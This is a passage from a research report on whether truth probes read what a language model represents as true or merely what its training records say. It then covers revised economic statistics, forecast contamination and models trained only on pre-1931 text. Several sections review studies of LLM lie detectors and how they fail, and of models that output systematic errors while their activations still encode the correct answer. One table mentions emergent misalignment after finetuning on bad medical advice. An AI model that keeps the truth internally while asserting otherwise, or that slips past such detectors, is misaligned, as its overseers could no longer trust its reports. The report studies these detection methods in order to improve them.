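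Jayabahu (2026) explains in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that if two labels agree on every training example, fitting a probe to one is the same calculation as fitting it to the other. He calls this *perfect aliasing*. For the location of Paris, "true" and "in reference books" are the same label, so a test of a probe also needs divergence cases, where the two labels differ. If the labels are opposite on every test example, the probe's AUROCs for them add up to 1, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 for the event has an AUROC of 0.1 for the record.

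### Fitting a probe without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid labels altogether. Their method pairs each statement s with its negation and looks for a direction that gives the two consistent probabilities, by minimising

loss = (p(s) + p(not s) − 1)² + min(p(s), p(not s))².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that assigns everything a probability of 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a loss of 0.25.

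Truth fits this pattern, but so do other properties. If Alice has an opinion about everything, she agrees with exactly one statement in each pair. *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the method can pick up the opinion of a character like Alice instead of the truth. Guidebooks that give 1894 for the misdated bridge likewise support "The bridge opened in 1894" and contradict its negation. A probe for what is printed in guidebooks could therefore have the same loss of 0.01 as a probe for the event.

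The loss also stays the same if the probe swaps true and false throughout, so the researcher still needs some labels to decide which end of the direction means "true".

### The "quirky" models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, tested probes on models that make systematic errors. They finetuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a false rule when it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rule for arithmetic, a sum was true only if its first digit was one too high, so 25 + 13 = 48 counted as true. Under his rule for geography, a region's most populous city counted as its capital.

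The researchers fitted probes to the models' activity on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. A probe that follows the model's output should reproduce Bob's errors, while one that follows the correct answer should classify 48 as false. The probes mostly followed the correct answer in the middle layers, but sometimes followed the output in later layers.

To measure this, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between wrong and right answers a probe recovered:

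share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's questions, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Alice's answers on Alice's questions. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers fitted it only to Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79 between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

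The consistency method did worse. It recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when the researchers fitted it to Alice's easy ones, and 15% when they fitted it to all the questions, including Bob's. The drop is disappointing because the method's main attraction is that it can use questions nobody knows how to answer.

The experiment is close to the one needed here, since Bob's errors follow a rule and the experimenters know both the right answer and the one Bob gives. But the models had learned arithmetic and geography in pretraining, before the researchers added Bob's errors, and training on Alice's correct answers then reinforced that knowledge. A weather station's log has no such second source of correct answers. The quirky models show that a network can retain the truth after learning to output a systematic error, but not that it would work out the truth if the direct records had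 been wrong from the start. The persona probes of Joshi and colleagues recovered both answers from networks trained from scratch, but that training corpus also stated the true answers directly.

### What a probe reads when a model plays Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) replaced Bob's invented rules with false beliefs that people once held. Llama 3.3 70B played 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a typical Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a Claude model wrote 120 statements in each of several categories.

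The main comparison is between two kinds of false statement. The character would probably have accepted *era-believed* statements, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. *Era-false* statements cover similar topics, but the character would have rejected them. A probe that reads only truth should score both kinds the same, while a probe that reads the character's opinion should score the era-believed ones higher.

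The researchers used four methods to make the model adopt a character:

- a detailed description in the prompt
- 32 questions in the prompt with first-person answers about the character's life
- finetuning on 300 answers written in character
- *open character training*, a longer process that trains the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on its own self-descriptions in character

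They fitted the probe to 800 true and 800 false plain statements and measured how each method changed its scores. The gap in the table is the change for era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones, in log-odds:

| Method | Answers that adopted the character's identity | Gap | Characters with a positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 100% | +0.86 | 15 of 15 |
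| 32 first-person answers | 50% | +0.46 | 15 of 15 |
| Finetuning on 300 answers | 98% | +0.93 | 15 of 15 |
| Open character training | Not given | +0.56 | 14 of 15 |

These gaps do not mean that Darwin's errors came to look true. At another layer, for example, the description in the prompt lowered scores for both groups of statements, and the gap arose because scores for his errors (the era-believed statements) fell by 0.91 while those for era-false statements fell by 1.88.

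To compare kinds of training, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled the scores so that ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. They also challenged the models on false claims and counted how often they defended them:

| Training | Shift in Llama 3.3 70B | Shift in Qwen 3 8B | Claims defended by Llama | Claims defended by Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 0.04 | 14% | 17% |
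| Open character training | 0.12 | 0.09 | 62% | 42% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 0.15 | 56% | 43% |

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, here mostly bad medical advice. Its row is not directly comparable with the others because the shift comes from different statements, such as denials of historical atrocities. The figures for open character training are also uncertain because the study describes them in one place as a rise in era-believed scores and in another as a rise relative to era-false scores.

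After Llama was finetuned on 300 answers, the probe gave false statements believed in the character's era a score of 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that are true today and that the character would also have accepted. The model could speak fluently as Darwin while the probe still placed his errors closer to the false statements than to the true ones. When challenged, the model usually gave up those errors, which is broadly consistent with the probe's scores.

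Sturgeon and colleagues also fitted a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it was right 95.2% of the time. The *cosine similarity* between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The network's activity therefore contained separate information about what is true and what people of the era believed, as an event-and-channel predictor would need.

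Two directions at right angles can still give related scores, because the numbers in a layer's activity are correlated. The truth probe's average scores are more direct evidence. They were −1.10 for era-believed statements, −0.97 for era-false ones, and +0.41 for statements that are true and that the era accepted. The second probe may also have relied partly on the type of claim. For example, the instructions asked for invented historical events as era-false statements and outdated theories as era-believed ones.

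The controls weaken the role-play result for Llama. At one layer, 32 first-person answers about the right character gave a gap of +0.88. Answers about other characters still gave +0.67, about three-quarters as much, and neutral facts gave +0.33 to +0.36. In Qwen, only answers about the right character gave a positive gap.

The study's main limitation here is that it cannot show whether the probe tracks events or modern records, because the two agree throughout. It separates an old record from a modern one, but modern textbooks also deny that the aether exists, so a probe for the contents of today's reference books would have given the same results.

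### What else a probe might follow

Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. They also placed the statements in the user's message, so the model did not have to assert them itself. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) instead collected 8,916 answers from three models acting both as ordinary assistants and as characters such as a flat-earther. They tested eight published probes, and many failed when true and false answers appeared under the same character's prompt.

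To find out why, they built three test sets in which truth conflicts with another property:

| Property | How the test opposes it to truth |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so a false answer becomes the more probable continuation |
| Character's belief | The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but does not tell the model to say so |
| Compliance | The prompt asks for square brackets, and the correct answer to 7 + 6 is "(13)" while the wrong one is "[11]" |

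Each of the eight probes failed at least one test. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three tests, so better training data can remove some of these confusions. But none of the tests includes claims about the world that most texts get wrong.

Context can also change a probe's readings. Poulis and colleagues cite Schouten and colleagues (2025), who found that adding a premise before a statement can change its score. In *Not One Belief* (2026), the readings of a probe fixed after the first turn of a conversation moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept in later turns. Slocum and colleagues also found that telling a model about its false training lowered the probe's scores for planted claims, more so when the claims were prompted than when they were finetuned. These results could mean that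 probes measure what the current text supports, but an estimate of the event should also change when the text adds good evidence. Irrelevant or obviously unreliable premises would be a better test, because they should not change that estimate.

The *polarity* objection is that a probe's scores may depend on whether a sentence contains "not". At layers 4–10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the city probe of Poulis and colleagues separated plain sentences almost perfectly but ranked negated ones backwards, with an AUROC near 0. It scored false sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in France" above true ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The probe may have detected little more than whether the city and country are associated. Probes fitted at the middle layers classified both kinds of sentence correctly, so the objection justifies testing many layers rather than rejecting truth probes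 altogether.

Bao and colleagues argue that the failure also depends on the model. Probes they fitted to plain statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B, four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This is encouraging, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success and used only one layer per model. For Llama 3.1 8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found that truth and polarity explained about equal shares of the variation between true and false statements. A later layer might have given that model a better result.

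Another possibility is that a model's answers and a probe differ only in how well they express uncertainty. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared the two in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are now very old models. GPT-J's results were:

| Questions | Accuracy of answers | Accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, from web searches | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ, science exam questions | 84.1% | 88.6% |
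| CREAK, claims written by crowd workers | 50.4% | 71.0% |

The probe and the model's answer rarely contradicted each other with high confidence, except on CREAK. When they disagreed, at least one of them was usually uncertain, so the disagreement doesn't show that the model held the truth and output something else. For example, the model might give 55% to 1894 as the year the bridge opened while the probe gives 55% to 1896. Their log-odds would differ by only 0.4, compared with 5.9 if both were 95% confident.

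The probe was also trained on labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT-2 XL on the questions, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but the probe was still 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

But calibration cannot explain the results from the quirky models. Rescaling a model's confidence does not change the order of its answers, and AUROC depends only on that order. A probe that accepts 38 where Bob accepts 48 must therefore have used information that the output did not reflect.

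### Crossing events with records

Bao and colleagues suspect that truth probes capture an overlap between what is widely accepted and what is true. To separate the two, a researcher needs statements in which acceptance and truth vary independently. Suppose bridge A is the misdated one, which opened in 1896 but is listed as 1894 in the guidebooks, and bridge B opened in 1902, the date on its plaque and in the guidebooks.

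| | Records say it is true | Records say it is false |
|---|---|---|
| True of the event | "Bridge B opened in 1902" | "Bridge A opened in 1896" |
| False of the event | "Bridge A opened in 1894" | "Bridge B opened in 1904" |

Existing truth probes are trained mostly on statements like the two about bridge B. A probe's output on the two about bridge A, the *off-diagonal* cells, shows whether it tracks events or their records.

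Let S(event, record) be the probe's average score in each cell, with T for true and F for false. The effect of the event on the score is

(S(T,T) + S(T,F) − S(F,T) − S(F,F)) / 2,

and the effect of the record is

(S(T,T) + S(F,T) − S(T,F) − S(F,F)) / 2.

Subtracting the record's effect from the event's effect leaves S(T,F) − S(F,T), the difference between the two cells where the event and the record disagree. Suppose S(T,T) is 0.9, S(T,F) is 0.6, S(F,T) is 0.5 and S(F,F) is 0.1. The event's effect is then 0.45 and the record's is 0.35, so the probe tracks both, the event slightly more. A test that used only S(T,T) and S(F,F) would have made it look like an excellent truth probe.

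The researcher can fit a probe to this dataset's bridge B cells and test it on the bridge A cells to see what an ordinary truth probe detects. The researcher can also fit a probe to all four cells, using the event as the label, and test it on new bridges to see whether the activity contains information about the event that the record does not provide. A third probe, trained with the record as the label, should succeed in both kinds of predictor, whereas the event probe should succeed only if the model estimates the event.

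A probe fitted on all four cells could also learn a shortcut. Popular errors may resemble one another, perhaps because some texts call them myths, and the probe could learn to mark statements as false based on that resemblance. The researcher should therefore leave a whole type of error out of the fitting data and test the probe on it. For instance, the researcher could fit the probe with wrong dates as the only errors, then test it on guidebooks that name the wrong architect.

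Small samples are another problem. With 50 independent statements in each off-diagonal cell, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard error of about 0.06, so a result of 0.58 would be weak evidence that a probe does better than chance.

A failed probe is also hard to interpret. Ideally, no training text gives 1896 directly, so the model has to infer it from evidence such as the reports about the ferry. Poulis and colleagues found that truth is much harder to read from activity when it depends on intermediate steps. On statements about how many of five listed cities were in a given country, a probe fitted to such statements reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one fitted to statements about two cities reached only 0.57.

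The dataset should therefore include bridges with equally indirect evidence but no false plaque. If a probe can recover the true dates of those bridges but not of the misdated ones, the false record has probably affected the model's estimate. If the probe can recover neither, it may be too weak.

### The experimenter's labels are records too

A crossed dataset needs correct labels for the event. If the experimenter takes these labels from the guidebooks, "Bridge A opened in 1894" moves into the true row and the off-diagonal cells end up empty.

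Such labels can make a probe that tracks the records look better than one that tracks events, as with ImageNet's mislabelled photographs. Training on these labels also favours a probe that tracks the records, as with the human simulator in the vault example.

Labels from other language models are no safer, since models often make the same mistakes. In one example from *JuryProbe* (2026), three model judges all accepted the claim that the baseball player Alex Rodriguez was suspended for 169 games. All three rejected it after seeing a reference that gave the number as 211.

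The role-play studies use labels that suit their own questions better than this report's. Sturgeon and colleagues asked a Claude model for statements that are false according to modern consensus, and that consensus is itself a record. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that each model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant. This ensures that the model has the relevant knowledge but removes every case in which the assistant follows a false record.

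A researcher may also correctly label a statement about which the model has no information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* notes that a probe with only two categories still sorts such statements into true and false, often with high confidence. It warns that the probe may then reflect the researcher's labelling choices instead of the model's representations. For obscure bridges, the researcher should add a third category for statements on which the training data give no evidence.

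The researcher therefore needs to label real cases using an independent check, and should leave out statements that the check cannot settle. Facts that can be calculated, such as the relative positions of Musselburgh and Gloucester, are easier to label.

An invented world avoids the problem because the experimenter decides what happened. In the proposed experiment on Ardovan, a researcher could fit a truth probe to statements about ordinary towns, then compare its scores for "Ardovan is in Hungary", which is true by design, and "Ardovan is in Portugal". If the probe reads an estimate of the town's location that accounts for copying, the Hungary statement should score higher no matter how many copied guidebook entries the model has seen. If the Portugal statement's score rises with the number of copies, either the model's estimate or the probe is tracking the number of records. Testing statements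 about towns for which the evidence is equally indirect but has not been copied would help show which.

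## Forecasts of statistics that are later revised

Most false records never receive an official correction, so a tester has to find an independent check for each one. Official statistics are an exception because the agencies that publish them also correct them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis announces how fast the economy grew in a quarter about a month after the quarter ends, before all the data have arrived. It then publishes a second and a third estimate, as *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) describes, and may keep revising the figure for years.

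A statistic's *first print* is the value first published, and its *revised value* is the value after later corrections. If the first print for a quarter's growth is 2.0% and the revised value is 2.6%, the question "How fast did the economy grow?" is a divergence case. Actual growth is the event, the first print is its record, and the revised value is a later record that is usually closer to the event.

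Many statistics are revised after they are first published. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) counts an average of 10.3 revisions for each US figure on gross domestic product (GDP) and 12.9 for each figure on payroll employment. Public archives keep every *vintage* of a statistic, meaning the figures as they stood on a given date, so a tester can look up both the original figure and the revised one.

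The revised value is only a partly independent check, because it comes from the same agency and some revisions change the statistic's definition or method instead of correcting a mistake. The largest revision in *Forecasting in the Fog*, 15.1 percentage points of annual growth, came with a 2023 overhaul of the national accounts. The tester therefore needs figures published late enough to include better data but early enough to avoid most of these changes. *MACROCAST* (2026), which presents a model for economic forecasting, uses the figures published about six months after the target date.

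### What one model recalled

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, a post-trained language model from Anthropic, without web search. For each past quarter, they used one prompt to ask for US GDP growth as initially released and another to ask for the value after all revisions. They ran each prompt ten times and averaged the answers.

They then used a regression to find how well the two published figures predicted the model's answer:

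model's answer = a + b × first print + c × revised value.

If the model recalled the requested figure perfectly, that figure would have a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. The weights for 1980–2019 were quite different:

| Figure requested | Constant a | Weight on first print | Weight on revised value | First print, weights forced to sum to 1 | Revised value, weights forced to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
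| First print | 1.12 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| Revised value | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The last two columns come from a version of the regression without a constant.

The model returned a blend of the first print and the revised value, weighted somewhat more toward whichever figure the prompt requested. If the first print was 2% and the revised value 3%, the weights in the last two columns predict an average answer of 2.34% when the prompt asks for the first print and 2.59% when it asks for the revised value. The difference between these answers is about a quarter of the revision. That share would be 1 if the model always returned the requested figure and 0 if it gave both prompts the same answer.

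Both kinds of predictor could produce such a blend. News stories usually report the first print, later analyses may use revised values, and many texts quote a figure without giving its vintage. A record-only predictor could mix these values. But an event-and-channel predictor might also give an intermediate value if it remembered a figure imprecisely and couldn't identify its vintage. The averages don't show whether the model blended the figures within each answer or gave the first print in some runs and the revised value in others.

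The model's accuracy is weak evidence that news coverage matters. For the 2010s, its root mean squared error (a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight) was 0.55 percentage points for first prints and 1.07 for revised values. For the 1980s and 1990s, it was slightly more accurate on revised values. Crane and colleagues suggest that online news since 2000 may have tilted the training data towards first prints.

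This version of Claude dates from June 2024, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the paired questions on a newer model. The blend may also differ between models of the same age. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the earliest estimate of GDP growth in each quarter from 1990 to its knowledge cutoff in October 2023. Its answers were off by an average of only 0.15 percentage points. They didn't ask for the revised values, so the result doesn't show whether GPT-4o could distinguish them from the earliest estimates.

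### Why recall is not forecasting

A model could answer both of Crane's questions perfectly by memorising a table of first-published and revised values, without estimating how the economy grew or how the agency measures growth. A forecast is a better test because no text contains the answer yet.

Testers often seek forecasts for past dates by telling a model to ignore everything that came later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o this instruction with a limit of 2010, then asked it whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before the limit and 98.0% for quarters after it. Beyond its real knowledge cutoff, it was right only 40% of the time. That last period contained about five quarters, so 40% probably means two out of five. Even so, almost no human forecaster could be right 98% of the time on this question, so recall is by far the most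 likely explanation for the high scores.

They also prove that a model's answers about a period covered by its training data can't show what it would have forecast without those data. A correct answer may come from skill or memory, and a wrong one may be a genuine forecast or an imitation of forecasts people made at the time. Training the model to forget doesn't solve this, because a tester who sees only its answers can't tell whether it has lost the information or just stopped using it openly.

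Hiding the date is unreliable too. In one example, GPT-4o identified the company (Ethan Allen), the quarter and the year of a call with investors even after the names, numbers, places and dates had been removed.

Later data can affect answers subtly. In another test, Crane and colleagues asked Claude for first prints and told it not to use data from later quarters. They compared its errors with the next quarter's surprise, the amount by which growth exceeded the forecast of a panel of professionals. For 1990–2024, excluding 2020, a one-point surprise was associated with an answer about 0.16 points higher for the previous quarter. This relationship was clear only with statistical controls for recent growth and the professionals' forecast, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

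Claude also made errors about when figures had become public. The researchers asked it which month's data were the latest available for 13 economic series on each day in a 60-week period. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one series cited a release that had not happened yet. An instruction to use only the data available on a certain date will therefore sometimes fail even if the model tries to follow it.

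### Forecasts made before the figure exists

Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, measured how much simulated forecasts exaggerate a model's ability. Every hour from May 2024 to June 2025, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for its forecast of US consumer price inflation in the current month and the next 12. In October 2025 they used the same prompt with past dates, starting in January 2019, to simulate earlier forecasts. The table compares its forecasts for the current month with those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland:

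| Target months | Type of forecast | Model's mean squared error | Cleveland's mean squared error | Ratio | Model wrong about direction of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 – April 2023 | Simulated, before the cutoff | 0.217 | 0.098 | 2.2 | 24% |
| May 2023 – April 2024 | Simulated, after the cutoff | 0.230 | 0.018 | 12.8 | 67% |
| May 2024 – June 2025 | Real time | 0.080 | 0.011 | 7.3 | 54% |

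The model's raw error was smallest in real time, but inflation was also much calmer then. The ratio of its error to Cleveland's accounts for this, and it rose sharply after the cutoff. In the middle row, the model did no better than in real time, which shows that a tester can safely simulate a date after the model's knowledge cutoff. But the cutoff can be hard to determine. OpenAI has given both April and December 2023 for this model, and Alam and colleagues used April.

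One simulated forecast shows the leak. With the date set to May 2021, 17.5% of the model's forecasts put inflation in May 2022 at 8.6%. Inflation had not exceeded 5% in the previous ten years, and the actual figure was 8.53%. But in real time, the model's forecasts for the following year hardly changed from month to month.

The study scores all forecasts against the August 2025 vintage, so it shows how memory contaminates forecasts but not whether the model was forecasting the first print or a revised value.

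Newer models have done better in real time. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with web search, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models made hourly estimates of 16 US indicators up to each official release from December 2025 to May 2026. The main score gives more weight to indicators that usually move share prices more, and 0 matches the median forecast in Bloomberg's survey of economists. GPT-5 tied with that median at +0.004, and the other three models scored below 0.

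This evaluation uses only the first published value of each statistic, which for GDP is the agency's advance estimate. That suits a score based on share prices, because investors react to the figure on the day it appears. But a model that has learned only to predict first published values could score as well as one that estimates both actual growth and the agency's error.

The models could also have found other people's forecasts of the first print online and copied them. Zhao and colleagues found no sign of this. The models' final estimates did not converge on the published forecasts, and their revisions did not follow those of the Federal Reserve banks. In a later sample of GPT-5's written reasons, 12.1% stated the vintage of the data. The model thus sometimes accounts for vintages when it calculates growth from an earlier figure, but that is very different from forecasting how the agency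 will revise the next figure.

The researchers let GPT-5 keep forecasting for five days after some releases. Its estimates of growth in the first quarter of 2026 moved from 2.1–2.3% to the published 2.0%. If a model can search the web, its forecast of the first print is therefore uncontaminated only if made before the release, whatever the model's training cutoff. The revised value remains unknown for much longer, so a tester can still ask the model to forecast it after the first print appears.

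### When the two forecasts should differ

Let F be the first print, R the revised value and I the information available to the model. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the expected value, written E, so

best forecast of R − best forecast of F = E(R | I) − E(F | I) = E(R − F | I).

The two forecasts should differ only by the revision that the model could predict. If this predictable revision is zero, an event-and-channel predictor gives the same number for both questions, and so does a record-only predictor that always forecasts the first print. The test then can't tell the two predictors apart, however large the actual revisions are.

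In 1986, the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro drew a distinction that helps identify these cases. A revision is *news* if the first print was the best estimate possible from the available data, so that only new data could change it. Nothing known at or before the release predicts such a revision, so the two predictors forecast the same number when revisions are pure news.

A revision is *noise* if the first print equals the revised value plus an unrelated measurement error, which the agency later removes. If that error averages zero and nobody can predict it, forecasts of the first print and of the revised value are still equal before the release. They differ after the release, because an unexpectedly high first print probably contains a positive error.

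Suppose a model expects growth of 2%, the revised value typically differs from that forecast by 1 point, and the first print contains a further random error of typically 0.5 points. If the first print is 3% and the errors follow the usual bell curve, the best forecast of the revised value is

2 + [1² / (1² + 0.5²)] × (3 − 2) = 2.8%.

The expected revision is −0.2 points. A record-only predictor that repeats the published figure would answer 3%.

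A tester can run this version without web search by choosing a quarter just before the model's cutoff, so that the training data contain the first print but not the later revisions. The model's recall of that quarter may be poor, though. Claude's errors on most of the series that Crane and colleagues tested roughly doubled over the last year before its cutoff, perhaps because fewer texts had discussed those months. Stating the first print in the prompt avoids this problem.

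The forecasts can differ before the release only if the first print has a systematic error, such as being 0.2 points too low on average. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (2026) cites work by the economist Aruoba that documents departures from the usual assumptions about revisions. The tester should therefore check a series' archived vintages for a predictable part of the revisions rather than assume that they are pure news. The same paper asks whether a model could forecast named vintages and separate its uncertainty about the first release from its uncertainty about the revision. Such forecasts would provide the answers this test needs.

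A record-only predictor could also forecast predictable revisions, because revised values are records too. It could learn from old tables that they are usually 0.2 points higher than the first values. A new fault in the channel would be harder to handle this way. Suppose a storm closes many factories and also delays their reports, and the agency says that it has assumed normal output for them. An event-and-channel predictor should forecast a downward revision, even if past revisions were mostly upward.

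### How many releases the test needs

Suppose first prints are 0.2 points too low on average, and the tester asks a model only one question per quarter, "What will GDP growth be?" On average, the model's answers should match the first prints if it forecasts the first print, and be 0.2 points higher if it forecasts the revised value. But single forecasts miss by much more than 0.2 points. GPT-4o's average error on GDP growth after its cutoff was 0.95 points, so it is reasonable to assume that forecast errors have a standard deviation of 1 point.

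With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of releases needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1² / 0.2² = 7.84 × 25 = 196.

That is 49 years of quarterly data, or more than 16 years for a monthly statistic with the same errors. The evaluation by Zhao and colleagues covered GDP for only two quarters. The number of releases needed falls with the square of the expected revision, so a revision of 0.5 points would need only 32 releases, while one of 0.1 points would need 784.

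Asking the model to forecast both figures removes most of this noise. An unforeseen strike might make growth a full point lower than the model predicted, but it can't affect two forecasts the model made beforehand. The tester subtracts one forecast from the other and doesn't have to wait for either figure.

What remains is the variation between runs of the same prompt. For Claude Sonnet 3.5, the standard deviation of its GDP answers for a given quarter was about 0.79 points. If the tester runs each of the two prompts m times, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.79 × √(2/m). This replaces the 1 point in the formula:

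| Design | Standard deviation per release | Releases needed | Time with quarterly data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question, compared with the first print | 1.00 | 196 | 49 years |
| Both questions, 10 runs each | 0.35 | 25 | About 6 years |
| Both questions, 100 runs each | 0.11 | 3 | 9 months |

These figures assume that the model predicts the same revision every quarter. In practice the predicted revision will vary, and results from three quarters would be weak evidence about other quarters, so the tester should spread the runs over several statistics and countries. The extra runs require only computing time.

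The paired answers show whether the model predicts a revision, but not whether that prediction is accurate. Checking that against new data would again be slow. If the unpredictable part of each revision has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, confirming an average revision of 0.2 points takes 49 releases. The tester should therefore estimate the expected revision from archived vintages before the test begins, and compare the difference between the model's paired answers with that estimate.

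A model asked for both a first print and a revised value may also give different numbers only because the wording implies that they should differ. Asking the questions in separate conversations, as Crane and colleagues did, reduces this risk. The tester should also include some statistics that agencies hardly ever revise and some whose first prints are usually too high, to expose a model that adds 0.2 points whenever the prompt contains the word "revised". With a model that has a much earlier knowledge cutoff, the tester could run the same paired test on decades of releases whose revisions are already in the archives.

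## Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before 1931 cannot have read the 1956 paper that corrected the accepted number of human chromosomes from 48 to 46. A tester today knows the right number, and can ask the model about this and other things that the records of its time had wrong. A right answer can't be a copy of the correction unless later text has leaked into the training data. The tester also doesn't have to wait to learn the truth, as they would when testing forecasts of statistics that an agency has yet to revise.

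The AI researcher Owain Evans calls these models "vintage". In a talk, *Vintage Large Language Models*, he proposed using them to test methods of prediction and scientific invention. They could also help distinguish the predictors compared here. A record-only predictor should repeat an error in the old text. An event-and-channel predictor can avoid the error only if the old text also contained evidence against it, so the test needs questions for which such evidence existed in the text.

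### Keeping later text out

TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and a knowledge cutoff of 1913. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained it on 54 billion tokens of English text, nearly 98% of it from books in Harvard's library (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). Talkie-1930 has 13 billion parameters and a corpus of 260 billion tokens from before 1931, including newspapers, scientific journals and patents (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026).

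Later text can enter such a corpus through a wrong date or a modern introduction to an old book. TypewriterLM correctly answered that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced this answer to a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882. Libraries can date a series by its first volume, so later volumes may appear older than they are. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because of a congressional journal that began in 1789. Talkie has some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. The model card for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* states that the standard version of GPT-1900, another such model, was trained on some text from after 1900.

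Post-training can also introduce modern knowledge into a model trained only on old text. Talkie's developers used one Claude model to rate its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. Luo and colleagues were stricter and built TypewriterLM's practice answers from old passages, using only words in the passage and a short list of function words such as "the".

To look for leaks, they collected 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. One test measures how surprising a model finds each event's description:

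surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes.

The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.60 for later ones. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for Talkie on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*. But unfamiliar vocabulary could cause much of the rise, and a few leaked documents would hardly change the average.

The other test requires the model to identify and date an event. Luo and colleagues used 1,744 events that a modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, could identify and date. A strictly correct answer gives the year and a correct detail that was not in the question. The relaxed score, in brackets, requires only the detail.

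| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930, post-trained | 1930 | 34.5% (53.3%) | 0.0% (0.9%) |
| Talkie-1930, base | 1930 | 2.9% (8.8%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| TypewriterLM, post-trained | 1913 | 6.2% (20.3%) | 0.1% (0.6%) |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% (6.1%) | 0.0% (0.4%) |
| GPT-1900, post-trained | 1900 | 5.6% (13.5%) | 0.0% (0.2%) |
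| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% (1.2%) | 0.0% (0.1%) |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% (0.5%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |

The low figures in the last column are weak evidence that the models' training text contains nothing about later events. TypewriterLM fails to recall about 80% of the earlier events even by the relaxed score, so its training text could describe many later events that it also fails to recall. TimeCapsuleLLM's clean result means almost nothing. A low average rate also doesn't rule out leakage on a particular question, because one leaked sentence about chromosomes would be enough to spoil the question about them. The tester should search the corpus for each correction, which is possible for TypewriterLM because Luo and colleagues released their data.

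### What the models know of their own time

A weak model's wrong answer is no evidence that the model follows records. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model of Classical Chinese that explains the internet in the language of Qing dynasty officials writing about manufacturing quotas. The answer is nonsense, though its grammar is perfect. If TypewriterLM gives a wrong figure for a physical constant, it may similarly have produced a fluent guess without having learned the old figure or the evidence against it.

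*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 texts published between 1831 and 1930, provides more evidence about Talkie. One of its two methods for scoring open models compares the probability a model gives to an authentic answer with the probabilities it gives to several wrong ones. Talkie's base version had the best overall score of the seven models tested this way. It preferred the authentic answer on 44.0% of the questions about knowledge and inference, compared with 34.1% for a model with the same design trained on modern web text.

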